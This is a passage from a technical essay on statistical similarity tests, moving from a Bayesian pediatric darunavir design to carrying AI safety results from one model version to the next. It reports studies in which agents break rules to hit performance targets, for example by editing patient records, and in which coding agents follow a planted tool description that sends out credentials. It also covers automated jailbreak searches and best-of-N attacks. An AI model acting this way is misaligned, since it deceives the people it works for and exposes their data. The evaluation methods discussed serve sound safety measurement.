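| 60 | 70% | 100% |
| 64 | 80% | 100% |

The design with 45 children controls type I error on every curve checked but reaches the desired power on only about half, so Cai and colleagues consider 50 children a better balance. With 55 children, the average type I error rate is 17.5%, which is within the limit, but only 20% of the curves stay within it.

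It is hard to see why adding five children would make the test so much less reliable, or why adding another five would mostly reverse the effect. Many of the individual rates may lie so close to 20% that a small simulation error could move them across it. It is harder to explain why, with 50 children, a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.99, the published average is 12.5% when every margin-level curve has a rate above 20%. A weighted average cannot be lower than all the rates in it. Either the simulations are very noisy or the two checks used different settings, and researchers should rerun the simulations before relying on any of these designs.

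The check also excludes any curve that rises above the adults' within the interval, although some of these curves satisfy the null hypothesis. For example, it omits children who respond 20 points less than adults at 2.5 but more than adults at high exposures. This shape is realistic, since the reconstructed darunavir curve crosses the adult curve near 3.1 and the informative part of the prior also assumes a crossing. The highest rate in the stability check therefore may not be the worst case.

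Other statisticians also disagree about averaging error rates. In their terms, the weights on η are the design prior, from which a simulation draws the true curves, and the analysis prior is the one researchers combine with the data. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the average type I error rate stays at its intended level when the two priors match. But this guarantee holds only if the design prior describes the truth well. When researchers borrow control-group data, Weru and colleagues advise calculating the error rate for every possible difference between the old and new controls, because the true difference is unknown.

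In *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs*, Murasaki, Ohigashi and colleagues (2026) studied a method that averages error rates over a design prior. An existing way of choosing that prior required about as many patients as a conventional trial, or more. Their alternative required fewer patients but let the conventional type I error rate rise above the intended level.

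### Why a weight of 0.1 can mean heavy borrowing

Cai and colleagues describe a weight of 0.1 as 10% borrowing from the adult trial. The weight is actually a prior probability. FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials interprets the weights in a mixture prior as the probability that each source of information applies. Once the data arrive, Bayes' theorem updates that probability:

posterior odds of the informative part = w / (1 − w) × f_inf / f_vague

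Here f_inf and f_vague are the probability densities that the informative and vague parts gave the observed data in advance. The vague part spreads its probability over a very wide range, so it gives any particular result a very low density. The informative part can therefore keep most of the weight even when it fits the data poorly.

An example with one coefficient shows the size of the effect. Suppose the estimate from the children's data has a standard error of 0.5, the informative prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, the vague prior has a standard deviation of 100, and w is 0.1. Before the data arrive, the predictive standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.5² + 0.1²), or about 0.51, under the informative prior and about 100 under the vague prior.

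Now suppose the estimate falls two predictive standard deviations from the informative mean. A conflict at least this large would occur only about 5% of the time if the informative prior were right. Without the factor common to both densities, f_inf is exp(−2)/0.51, or 0.265, and f_vague is 1/100, or 0.01, so their ratio is 26.5. Multiplying by the prior odds of 0.1/0.9 gives posterior odds of 2.95, so the informative prior gets about 75% of the weight.

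The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates and for narrower vague priors, all centered on the informative mean, with w = 0.1 throughout.

| Distance of the estimate from the informative mean, in predictive standard deviations | Vague SD 100 | Vague SD 10 | Vague SD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 69% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 19% | 2% | 1% |

With a standard deviation of 100, the data increase the weight on the informative prior unless the estimate is more than about 3.2 predictive standard deviations away. Choosing 100 therefore strengthens the borrowing, even though it seems to express ignorance.

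Statisticians call this effect Lindley's paradox. Weru and colleagues found it in simulated trials with 20 current patients and 15 from an earlier study. When the two groups differed moderately, a very vague second component left a high weight on the earlier data. They recommend a second component with about as much information as one patient's data, either centered on the new data or given heavier tails than a normal distribution. They also advise simulating its effect in small trials.

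In *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025), Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues considered a trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and a prior worth 100 earlier controls. When the prior's second component was almost flat, the analysis kept borrowing from the earlier controls however much they differed from the new ones. The type I error rate rose from nearly zero to nearly 100% as the true response of the new controls moved from 0.2 standard deviations below the earlier mean to 0.5 above it.

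Ratta and colleagues do not reject vague priors, but they recommend choosing the weight and variance together, because many combinations of the two give almost the same posterior. The center of a wide component hardly matters, and with a suitable weight, such a component controls type I error better when the old and new data conflict strongly. In the single-coefficient example, a weight of about 0.004 would leave the informative prior with 10% of the posterior weight at two predictive standard deviations. Cai and colleagues fixed the standard deviation at 100 and tried no weight below 0.1.

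The effect appears to be just as large in the darunavir design, although the calculation is rougher because the curve has two coefficients. Suppose the best-fitting curve for 45 children is the shifted one, 20 points below the adults' at 2.5. If the priors for a and b are independent, a normal approximation still leaves roughly three-quarters of the posterior weight on the informative values for both coefficients. Those values describe children almost identical to adults.

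The simulated error rates already include this heavy borrowing, so the calibration limits its consequences on average, regardless of what the weight means. But Cai and colleagues also suggest w = 0.1 if a regulator prefers to use as little adult information as possible, and a regulator could easily misread that number. FDA's draft recommends reporting an effective sample size, which expresses the information in a prior as an equivalent number of patients, and recalculating it after the trial if the amount of borrowing depends on the data.

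### What a stricter threshold costs

If borrowing raises the type I error rate, researchers can lower the rate again by raising the posterior threshold. For many simple trials, this cancels the benefit of borrowing. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that when a uniformly most powerful test exists, no method of borrowing from fixed earlier data can increase power without also increasing type I error. A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test with the same type I error rate has more power, whatever the true effect.

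In their example, a trial has 40 children and the drug is of interest only if more than 20% respond. The best test at the 5% level requires at least 13 responders and has a type I error rate of 4.3%. A Bayesian analysis that borrows adult data also reduces to a minimum number of responders, because the adult data are already fixed. If borrowing lowered that minimum to 11, the power to detect a true response rate of 35% would rise from about 69% to 88%, but the type I error rate would rise to 16%. Raising the decision threshold to restore the original error rate would return the minimum to 13 and eliminate the gain in power.

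The proof does not directly cover the largest gap between two logistic curves, for which nobody has shown that a uniformly most powerful test exists. The darunavir simulations show a similar trade-off, with power and type I error generally rising together as the weight increases.

Some researchers accept the higher error rate. In *Bayesian methods*, the planners of the sepsis trial TIGRIS explain why they used an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, to build a prior that favors the treatment. They acknowledge that with a 95% threshold, the chance of wrongly finding a benefit is above 5%, and that a 99% threshold would remove the gain in power. They think that objecting to this tradeoff means objecting to any use of a favorable prior.

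Borrowing works best when researchers have good reason to believe the two groups are close. Weru and colleagues simulated trials with 20 patients in each arm and earlier data on controls. If the old and new controls could differ by at most 0.1 standard deviations, borrowing added up to 10 percentage points of power while keeping the type I error rate below the intended 2.5%. If they could differ by up to 0.5, the maximum gain was less than 1 point and the error rate could reach 5%. A similarity test checks whether the groups are close, so the justification for borrowing has to come from other evidence, such as a shared disease mechanism.

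### Sensitivity checks and FDA's draft guidance

To test whether their choices affected the result, Cai and colleagues changed the weights on η, doubled the share of exposures inside the tested interval relative to the rest, and raised the assumed deviations from 5% of the adult log odds to 10% and 15%. With a threshold of 0.95, the same designs remained the best candidates each time. This is reassuring about those settings, especially the weights on η, which are otherwise arbitrary.

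None of these changes tests an informative prior that is badly wrong, because even a 15% deviation puts the children's curve only about 2 points below the adults' at an exposure of 2.5. The checks also kept the vague standard deviation of 100, the 1,000 synthetic points and the adult coefficients fixed, so they do not address the problem of heavy borrowing.

FDA's January 2026 draft guidance describes calibration as one way to set the threshold for the posterior probability. The threshold is raised until the type I error rate falls to a target, typically 2.5% in a one-sided test. FDA considers this suitable when the Bayesian analysis mainly serves to run a complicated adaptive trial, or when the prior contains no relevant outside information. When the prior borrows outside information, a company and FDA can agree to interpret the posterior probability directly instead. A probability of 0.95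 then means a 5% chance that the conclusion is wrong, but only if the prior accurately summarizes what was known before the trial.

The darunavir design doesn't fit either approach exactly. It borrows adult data and calibrates the decision threshold, but to an average error rate of 20%, eight times the usual target. That target is for trials meant to prove that a drug works. A similarity test is only part of the case for extrapolation, so a looser limit may be defensible, but someone would have to justify it. Reading the posterior probability directly would be harder to defend, because almost nobody could claim to know the children's coefficients to within a few thousandths before the trial. Cai and colleagues leave the final choice of design to discussions with regulators.

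FDA also advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a prior borrows. Borrowing assumes that the earlier data are relevant, so FDA considers it inconsistent to judge the prior by how it performs when the drug has no effect. FDA adds that priors of this kind borrow less when the new data conflict with the old, which limits the increase in error. This second argument is weaker for a mixture prior with a very vague component and a weight of 0.1, because it can keep borrowing when the conflict is moderate.

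Even without calibration, FDA expects evidence about how a design performs. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets the draft as requiring explicit success criteria, well-justified priors and an evaluation of the design's performance before the trial. In the draft, FDA asks companies to simulate a wide range of conflicts between the prior and the new data, including the case where the drug has no effect in the target population. FDA also asks them to compare a complex design with simpler ones. For Cai and colleagues' design, the obvious simpler one is the same test with w = 0. An AI developer could often simply use that version, since running more prompts on a successor model is usually much easier than recruiting more children.

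## Choosing what to transfer and which AI curve to measure

It isn't obvious why developers would need a similarity test when they can easily run more prompts on a successor model. The test requires the successor's whole harm-rate curve. A developer who has that curve can compare it directly with the highest harm rate the company will accept, so the predecessor's results add nothing.

This objection is right whenever the harm rate on those prompts is all the developer wants to know. A similarity test saves work only if the curve is easy to measure and stands in for a result that is hard to obtain, such as one from a human study or weeks of attacks by specialists. The developer then measures the curve again on the successor and carries over the earlier result. This requires separate evidence that the curve and the result are linked.

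### A cheap curve for a costly result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already pairs automated tests with more laborious ones. OpenAI runs the automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", on every model the framework covers. They measure proxies for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds that OpenAI sets in advance. "Deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, check whether the automated results are right. If a model stays below the thresholds, OpenAI's internal safety group may recommend no further action.

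Some conclusions also carry over under the framework without any similarity test. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model it has judged to be below its "High" capability threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. These rules date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting them.

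Research on biology shows that computer-based tests, which are easier to run, can fail to predict results in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a laboratory for eight weeks, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. They chose models that did well on biology benchmarks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

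Too few people finished for the trial to rule out an effect of AI. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, also with wide uncertainty. The trial does show that a large gain on a computer doesn't guarantee an equally large gain in the laboratory.

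To support the link, a developer needs several models that have both a curve and a result from the expensive evaluation. If models with similar curves also had similar expensive results, and models with different curves did not, the curve would be a reasonable stand-in. Testing this will be difficult for laboratory studies, most of which are likely to be too small for real statistical power, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). It should be easier for attacks by specialists, because a developer who has commissioned them for five earlier models can check whether an automated curve would have predicted what the specialists found.

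The curve must also measure whatever determines the result that is expensive to obtain. A refusal curve cannot replace a laboratory study by itself, because a newer model might refuse as often as the older one but give much better help when it answers.

### Writing the claim

"Model B is as safe as model A" is too vague to test. A testable claim names a source result, a target, a curve and the conditions under which the transfer holds, as in this invented example:

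- **Source result:** Over six weeks, specialists attacking model A in the company's chat product obtained harmful answers to 4 of 60 requests.
- **Target:** Model B, in the version released on a stated date, in the same product.
- **Curve:** The share of 400 other requests for which an automated attack produces at least one harmful answer within N attempts, for N from 1 to 100.
- **Conditions:** Both models have the same standing instructions, tools, filters and sampling settings, the same judge scores both, and results from earlier models show that the curve predicts what specialists find.

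If the curves pass the test, the developer can use the specialists' result as evidence about model B in that product. A pass does not cover a version of the product that can browse the web, or a type of harm missing from the 400 requests. The specialists must also have tested model A itself, because a result transferred to model A from an older model raises further problems.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

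The levels on the horizontal axis should have a clear order, meaningful spacing and the same meaning for both models. Drug exposure nearly meets all three conditions, but the candidate axes for AI models vary in how well they meet them.

| Axis | Order | Spacing | Same for both models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of request | Depends on expert judgment | No natural unit | The prompts are, but a model may not follow the experts' order |
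| Number of attempts | Clear | A count | Yes, if the attack and settings are the same |
| Length of conversation | Clear | A count, but turns differ in content | Only partly, because each model's replies become part of the conversation |
| Degree of pressure | Depends on the evaluator's labels | No natural unit | Often not |

Changing the spacing between levels changes where the largest true gap falls on the axis, but not its size. Spacing does affect a fitted logistic curve, which assumes that equal steps along the axis change the log odds by equal amounts. The fit therefore depends on whether the evaluator places level 3 halfway between levels 2 and 4 or close to one of them. If the levels have an order but no unit, as in a refusal dataset that grades requests from one to five, estimating the rate at each level separately and testing the largest gap is safer.

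Even the order may not hold for every model. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts in several risk tiers. Grok 4.20 and four Anthropic models refused more as the risk rose. DeepSeek R1 refused a different subset of prompts, and its refusal pattern was anti-correlated with theirs. A single rising curve would describe the first five models well but would describe DeepSeek R1 badly.

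Two conversations of the same length can expose a model to very different things. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an AI attacker tried to wear down other models over several turns but sometimes refused to continue. Because of these refusals, Gemini faced only seven of its 10 possible attack turns, so the study warns against comparing its failure rate directly with those of Claude and GPT-5.2.

The content of a turn matters too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models 60 questions that each called for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Models were on average 17.8 percentage points less likely to answer the opinion question when they had first answered a harmless factual question. A harmless first question had little effect on whether models answered requests from public test sets.

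Pressure is the least reliable of these axes. In another part of the experiment, Jordan first made a more extreme version of each request, which the models usually declined, and then asked the original question. Claude Opus 5 answered 65.8% of the time after this, up from 29.3% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A similarity test should fail such a pair. But an evaluator might combine several persuasion techniques into "pressure level 3", and a technique that works on one model and backfires on another could then be offset by one with the opposite pattern, which would hide the difference.

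### The number of attempts

Using the number of attempts as the horizontal axis avoids most of these problems. The curve then shows the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer within N attempts. It never falls, because a request that has produced a harmful answer within 10 attempts has also done so within 100. Two models can have very different curves even when their failure rates on a single attempt are identical.

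Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula for it. Suppose each attempt at a particular request has the same chance θ of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others. The chance of no harmful answer in N attempts is then (1 − θ)^N. Some requests have a higher θ than others, and Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). Averaging over all requests gives:

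share failing within N attempts = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

Suppose the predecessor's rates follow Beta(0.5, 9.5) and the successor's follow Beta(5, 95). Both distributions have a mean of 5%, so a test with one attempt per request could not distinguish the models, however many requests it used.

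| Attempts | Predecessor, Beta(0.5, 9.5) | Successor, Beta(5, 95) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | 31% | 39% | 8 |
| 20 | 44% | 61% | 17 |
| 50 | 60% | 87% | 27 |
| 100 | 71% | 97% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 90% | Over 99.9% | 10 |

The predecessor's failures are concentrated in certain requests. About a third of its requests have a failure rate below 1% per attempt, and many of these produce no failures in 100 attempts. Only about 1 in 300 of the successor's requests has a rate that low, so nearly all of them eventually produce a failure if attempts continue. The gap between the two models' curves peaks at almost 28 points near 65 attempts. With a 10-point margin and enough data, this pair would pass a test that stopped at 10 attempts but fail one that continued to 100.

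This curve is logistic in the logarithm of N only when α is 1. The formula then reduces to N/(β + N), so the odds of failure are N/β and the slope is 1. For other values of α, the developer should fit α and β instead of the logistic coefficients, and can otherwise run the Bayesian test as before.

Feng and colleagues also give a simpler approximation for large N, but it is badly wrong here. It assumes that N is much larger than β, so it puts the successor's failure rate after 100 attempts at 14% instead of 97%. The exact formula takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

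Estimating α and β requires repeated attempts at each request. In simulations with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that estimates improved greatly between 5 and 10 attempts per request, and that 50 attempts gave nearly the same precision as 1,000. They also used real data from 100 attempts per request to predict the failure rate after 1,000, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Their preferred method was wrong by 1.7 points on average and by 6 points at most. A simpler method, which in effect assumes that a request with no failures so far will never fail, was wrong by 12 points on average. Because a 6-point error could account for more than half of a 10-point margin, a developer who cares about the failure rate after 1,000 attempts should attempt at least some requests 1,000 times.

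Attempt counts are also comparable between the two models only if the attack suits both equally well. An attack developed against the predecessor may be better suited to it than to the successor, in which case 100 attempts put less pressure on the successor.

### Keeping the judge fixed

The vertical axis depends on a judge, usually another AI model that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One judge model used each version to label the same answers, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording.

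These shifts do not cancel when a developer compares two models. GPT-4.1's harm rate varied by only 2.1 points across the 12 versions, so the gap between it and DeepSeek V3 was 10 points with one wording and 32 with another. A pair of models could pass or fail a similarity test because of a few words in the judge's instructions. Zhang had no human labels for checking which wording was most accurate, so choosing one in advance makes the comparison consistent but not necessarily accurate.

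Simple rules for detecting refusals can also distort comparisons. Across 7,664 prompts, Jordan found that searching for standard refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but two AI judges agreed on a refusal for only 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal and then answers. Opus 5 refuses more conversationally, and its rate was 7.0% by the phrase search and 11.5% by the judges. The gap between the two models was therefore about 26 points by the phrase search and about 9 by the judges.

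Judging errors also accumulate as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 63% of requests at least once in 100 attempts even if the model never gives a harmful answer. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would still wrongly flag nearly 10% of requests. A developer who measures many attempts should have people check a sample of the flagged answers.

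Replacing the judge with a newer version can also change the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on up to 348 research proposals, giving both versions the same proposals and instructions. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 selected proposals, but the difference on a larger set was too small to distinguish from zero. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments varied between proposals.

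If all scores shift but the order of the items stays the same, Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating the new scores. If the order changes, they recommend rescoring the old items or keeping the old judge. If nearly all scores become the same, they advise against using the new judge. They propose an audit of about 200 calls to tell these cases apart. They set the audit's thresholds after seeing much of the data, but with those thresholds fixed, the audit gave a matching diagnosis for two further pairs of judges.

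None of these judges was scoring harmful answers, and the effects varied with the task. For example, both Mistral versions still separated good items from bad ones when reviewing code. A developer would therefore need to run the audit on answers whose harmfulness people have already assessed.

A simpler safeguard for a similarity test is to keep the reference model's answers and have one judge score them together with the target's. People often neglect this. According to *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), nobody had rescored 26 of the 30 entries on a safety leaderboard for robot-control models after the scoring code was revised. The paper recommends recording the exact version of the scoring system and keeping logs detailed enough to rescore old runs without repeating them.

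### Which layer refuses

A request can go unanswered because a filter blocks it before it reaches the model, the model refuses, or another filter blocks the answer. In Jordan's 7,664 prompts, an input filter blocked 794 of those sent to Opus 5, and the model refused 790. About half of what a user would experience as refusals by Opus 5 therefore came from the filter. Haiku 4.5, from the same company, had no input blocks.

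The responsible layer can change between a model and its immediate successor. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of questions hidden in stories, recorded filter blocks on 206 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5 and on 585 of 600 with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's 14 answers scored between 0.91 and 1.00, so the low number of answers did not reflect low ability. That number also gives almost no information about how often Fable 5.1 itself would have refused, because the blocked requests never reached the model.

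A total refusal rate can hide such a change. Suppose a predecessor with no filter refuses 60% of requests at every level of severity. Its successor refuses 20%, and a new filter blocks another 40%. The two total refusal curves are identical, so they would pass any similarity test. If the company later sold the successor without the filter, the refusal rate would fall from 60% to 20%.

How users reach a model matters for the same reason. *RefusalBench* found that refusal rates on identical prompts differed by up to 94.5 points between models, and that the highest rates were concentrated among models the researchers reached through Anthropic's service. The study attributes this mainly to the service as a whole rather than to the models' weights, the numbers learned in training.

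The source result determines which layers belong in the curve. If specialists attacked model A through the public product, they faced all of its filters, so the curve should include those filters. Hong and colleagues gave their participants models with the safety classifiers switched off, so a curve from the filtered product would not match their trial.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) offers a good template for recording the layers. It assigns every prompt to one of four outcomes: input blocked, model refused, output blocked, or answered. The four counts add up to the number of prompts, so a developer who records them at each level can later calculate a curve for any layer. The labels still need checking, because one of the three refusals the study recorded on harmless prompts without the filter was actually an answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

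### What to register before testing

Many of these choices could turn a failed test into a pass, so the developer should write them down and date them before seeing any results from the target:

1. The source result, target, curve and conditions, with the evidence that the curve predicts the source result.
2. The horizontal axis, its levels, the interval to test, and the formula for the curve, with an alternative in case it fits poorly.
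3. The requests, the number of attempts at each, and a rule for attempts that end in a technical error.
4. The exact model versions, access route, standing instructions, tools, sampling settings and answer format, which can itself change the results.
5. The layers that count toward the curve, with separate totals for all four outcomes.
6. The judge's exact version and full instructions, a few alternative wordings to try afterward, and the number of labels that people will check.
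7. A commitment to score the reference and target answers with the same judge and to keep both sets.
8. The margin, the direction of the test, the prior, the posterior threshold and the error rates from simulation.
9. The decision that will follow a pass or a failure, and the later changes to the model or product that would cancel a pass.

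## How much safety results change between model versions and deployment settings

A developer about to test a successor model could use the predecessor's results as a prior. The weight they deserve depends on how much safety results have changed in earlier updates. Several recent studies ran the same tests on models and their successors, or on one model in several settings, and the changes ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points.

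### Nine updates under pressure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios that give an AI agent an incentive to break a rule to meet a performance target. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial each day, but only 30 patients on file qualify, and the agent can edit patient records. Each scenario has two wordings, so each model gets up to 80 runs. A panel of four AI judges scores each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as misconduct.

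Li and colleagues put nine predecessor-successor pairs through the same scenarios. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model family | Old rate | New rate | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen small, 3 to 3.6 | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2, 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
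| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| Minimax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen large, 3 to 3.6 | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

The misconduct rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, but only the Grok and GPT intervals exclude zero. The other seven pairs could still differ, and only the Claude Opus interval lies entirely within 10 points of zero. If only an increase of more than 10 points counts against the successor, five pairs pass: Claude Opus, Minimax, Gemini Pro, GLM and the large Qwen. Kimi and the small Qwen fail because 40 scenarios are too few to rule out a rise of 15 points or more.

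The severity of misconduct can also change while its rate stays stable. GLM's rate fell by only 5.4 points, but its average severity score fell from 1.96 to 0.92.

Some of these pairs skip versions, such as GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so the changes may be larger than those between consecutive releases. AI judges produced all the scores, and no human checked them.

### Coding agents

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of coding agents, and all three improved. The benchmark has 212 software tasks that contain a hazard, such as a tool description that tells the agent to send secret credentials along with a query. Each agent attempts each task four times, programs check whether the harm happened, and a single harmful run makes the task a failure. Each task also has a harmless twin, and a task counts only if the agent completes the twin every time, so an agent cannot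 look safe just because it is incapable.

The researchers compared two generations of each model on tasks that both could do, in the same surrounding software. Their counts imply that the failure rate over 812 combinations of task and software fell from 86% with Qwen3.5-27B to 48% with Qwen3.8-27B. For Claude Opus, the rate over 719 combinations fell from 56% with version 4.6 to 25% with version 4.8. The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6-Sol was smaller, from 67% to 60%, on slightly different sets of tasks.

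Safe results carried over from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 more reliably than harmful ones. Opus 4.8 caused harm in just seven of the 316 combinations where Opus 4.6 caused none, and in 176 of the 403 where Opus 4.6 did cause harm. A developer can't count on this pattern, because the Grok and GPT updates in ODCV-Bench showed the opposite pattern.

Opus's failure rate also fell unevenly, by 40.4 points on attacks hidden in files and command output but by 20.6 points on harmful requests from the user. Some of the change may come from settings rather than training, since in one of the software packages Opus 4.6 ran with extended reasoning off and Opus 4.8 ran with it on.

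### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models. For each model, an automated search started from 400 harmful requests and evolved a varied collection of attacks. The share of final attacks that produced a harmful answer was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

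Mitra ran each search three times from different random starting points, called seeds. All three Gemma 3 results are higher than every result for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. But with three results per generation, the smallest possible p-value for comparing two generations is 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three separate them completely. Mitra therefore does not claim statistical significance. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the generations differ in size as well as in training.

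Success rates for some categories of attack changed more between versions than the overall rates did. Attacks seeking misinformation succeeded 17% of the time against Gemma 2 and 80% against Gemma 3. Attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4. A developer who carried over the overall rate from one version to the next would badly misestimate the rate for either category.

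Mitra also replayed each model's attacks on the other generations. At most 6.7% of the attacks evolved against any other generation worked on Gemma 3. Someone who reused the Gemma 2 attacks would have seen the success rate fall from 19% to below 7% and concluded that Gemma 3 was safer, even though new attacks succeeded 34% of the time. A similarity test should therefore keep the same attack method but search for new attacks on the successor.

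An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates of 34% to 69%. Most of the extra answers were not harmful. The four models were in the same order under both counts, but the gaps between them differed in size, so a refusal curve is a poor substitute for a harm-rate curve.

### Looking for whole curves

None of these comparisons gives a curve for both a model and its successor. The closest candidate is *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), which tested whether four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, can predict their own refusals. It used 300 requests at five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The paper mentions actual refusal rates for only two levels, 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4, and does not separate them by model, so the largest gap between the two Sonnets' refusal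 rates cannot be calculated from these numbers.

They do show how steep a refusal curve can be. For example, moving a logistic curve through those two points a quarter of a level to the left raises the refusal rate from 0.3% to only 1.4% at level 3, but from 57% to 86% at level 4. A small difference in where two models begin to refuse can therefore make their refusal rates differ by more than almost any margin, and a test without requests near that point would miss it. Adding several levels between 3 and 4 would help.

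ODCV-Bench tests each scenario at two levels of pressure. One version orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only says that the target matters. Eight of the 12 current models misbehaved more often under the direct order. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved less often, by 2.5 to 7.5 points. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are another reason not to assume that misbehavior rises with pressure in every model.

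### The same model inside other software

Safety results might carry over better between deployment settings than between model versions, because a new setting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The largest test of this, David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered alone and inside three kinds of software, giving 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in advance.

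The first kind of software let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticize the answer, which could then be revised. The third split each question into parts, had the model answer each part separately, and combined the answers. The table gives the share of safe answers without this software, followed by the change in percentage points with each kind.

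| Model | Alone | With tools | With a critic | With split questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

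In the pooled results, the first two kinds passed the equivalence test. Their 90% intervals, −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3, were well inside the margin. Both differences were statistically significant but too small to matter. Splitting the questions clearly failed the test, with a 95% interval of −8.1 to −6.4.

The pooled passes are weak evidence about any one model. With the critic, the estimated change was nearly 4 points in three of the six models, and the gain for Llama 4 offset part of the losses for GPT-5.2 and Mistral.

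Sycophancy is the most extreme case. Splitting the questions lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4 (from 11.0% to 29.8%), but changed the pooled share by only 0.4 points. A developer who set a prior for Opus from the pooled result would have expected almost no change.

Much of the drop in scores from splitting questions probably comes from the test rather than the models' values. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the software usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, three other models recovered 40% to 66%, and Llama 4 recovered none. Opus 4.6 had helped build the testing code, but splitting still lowered scores by 5.6 points when Opus was excluded.

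### The format of the answer

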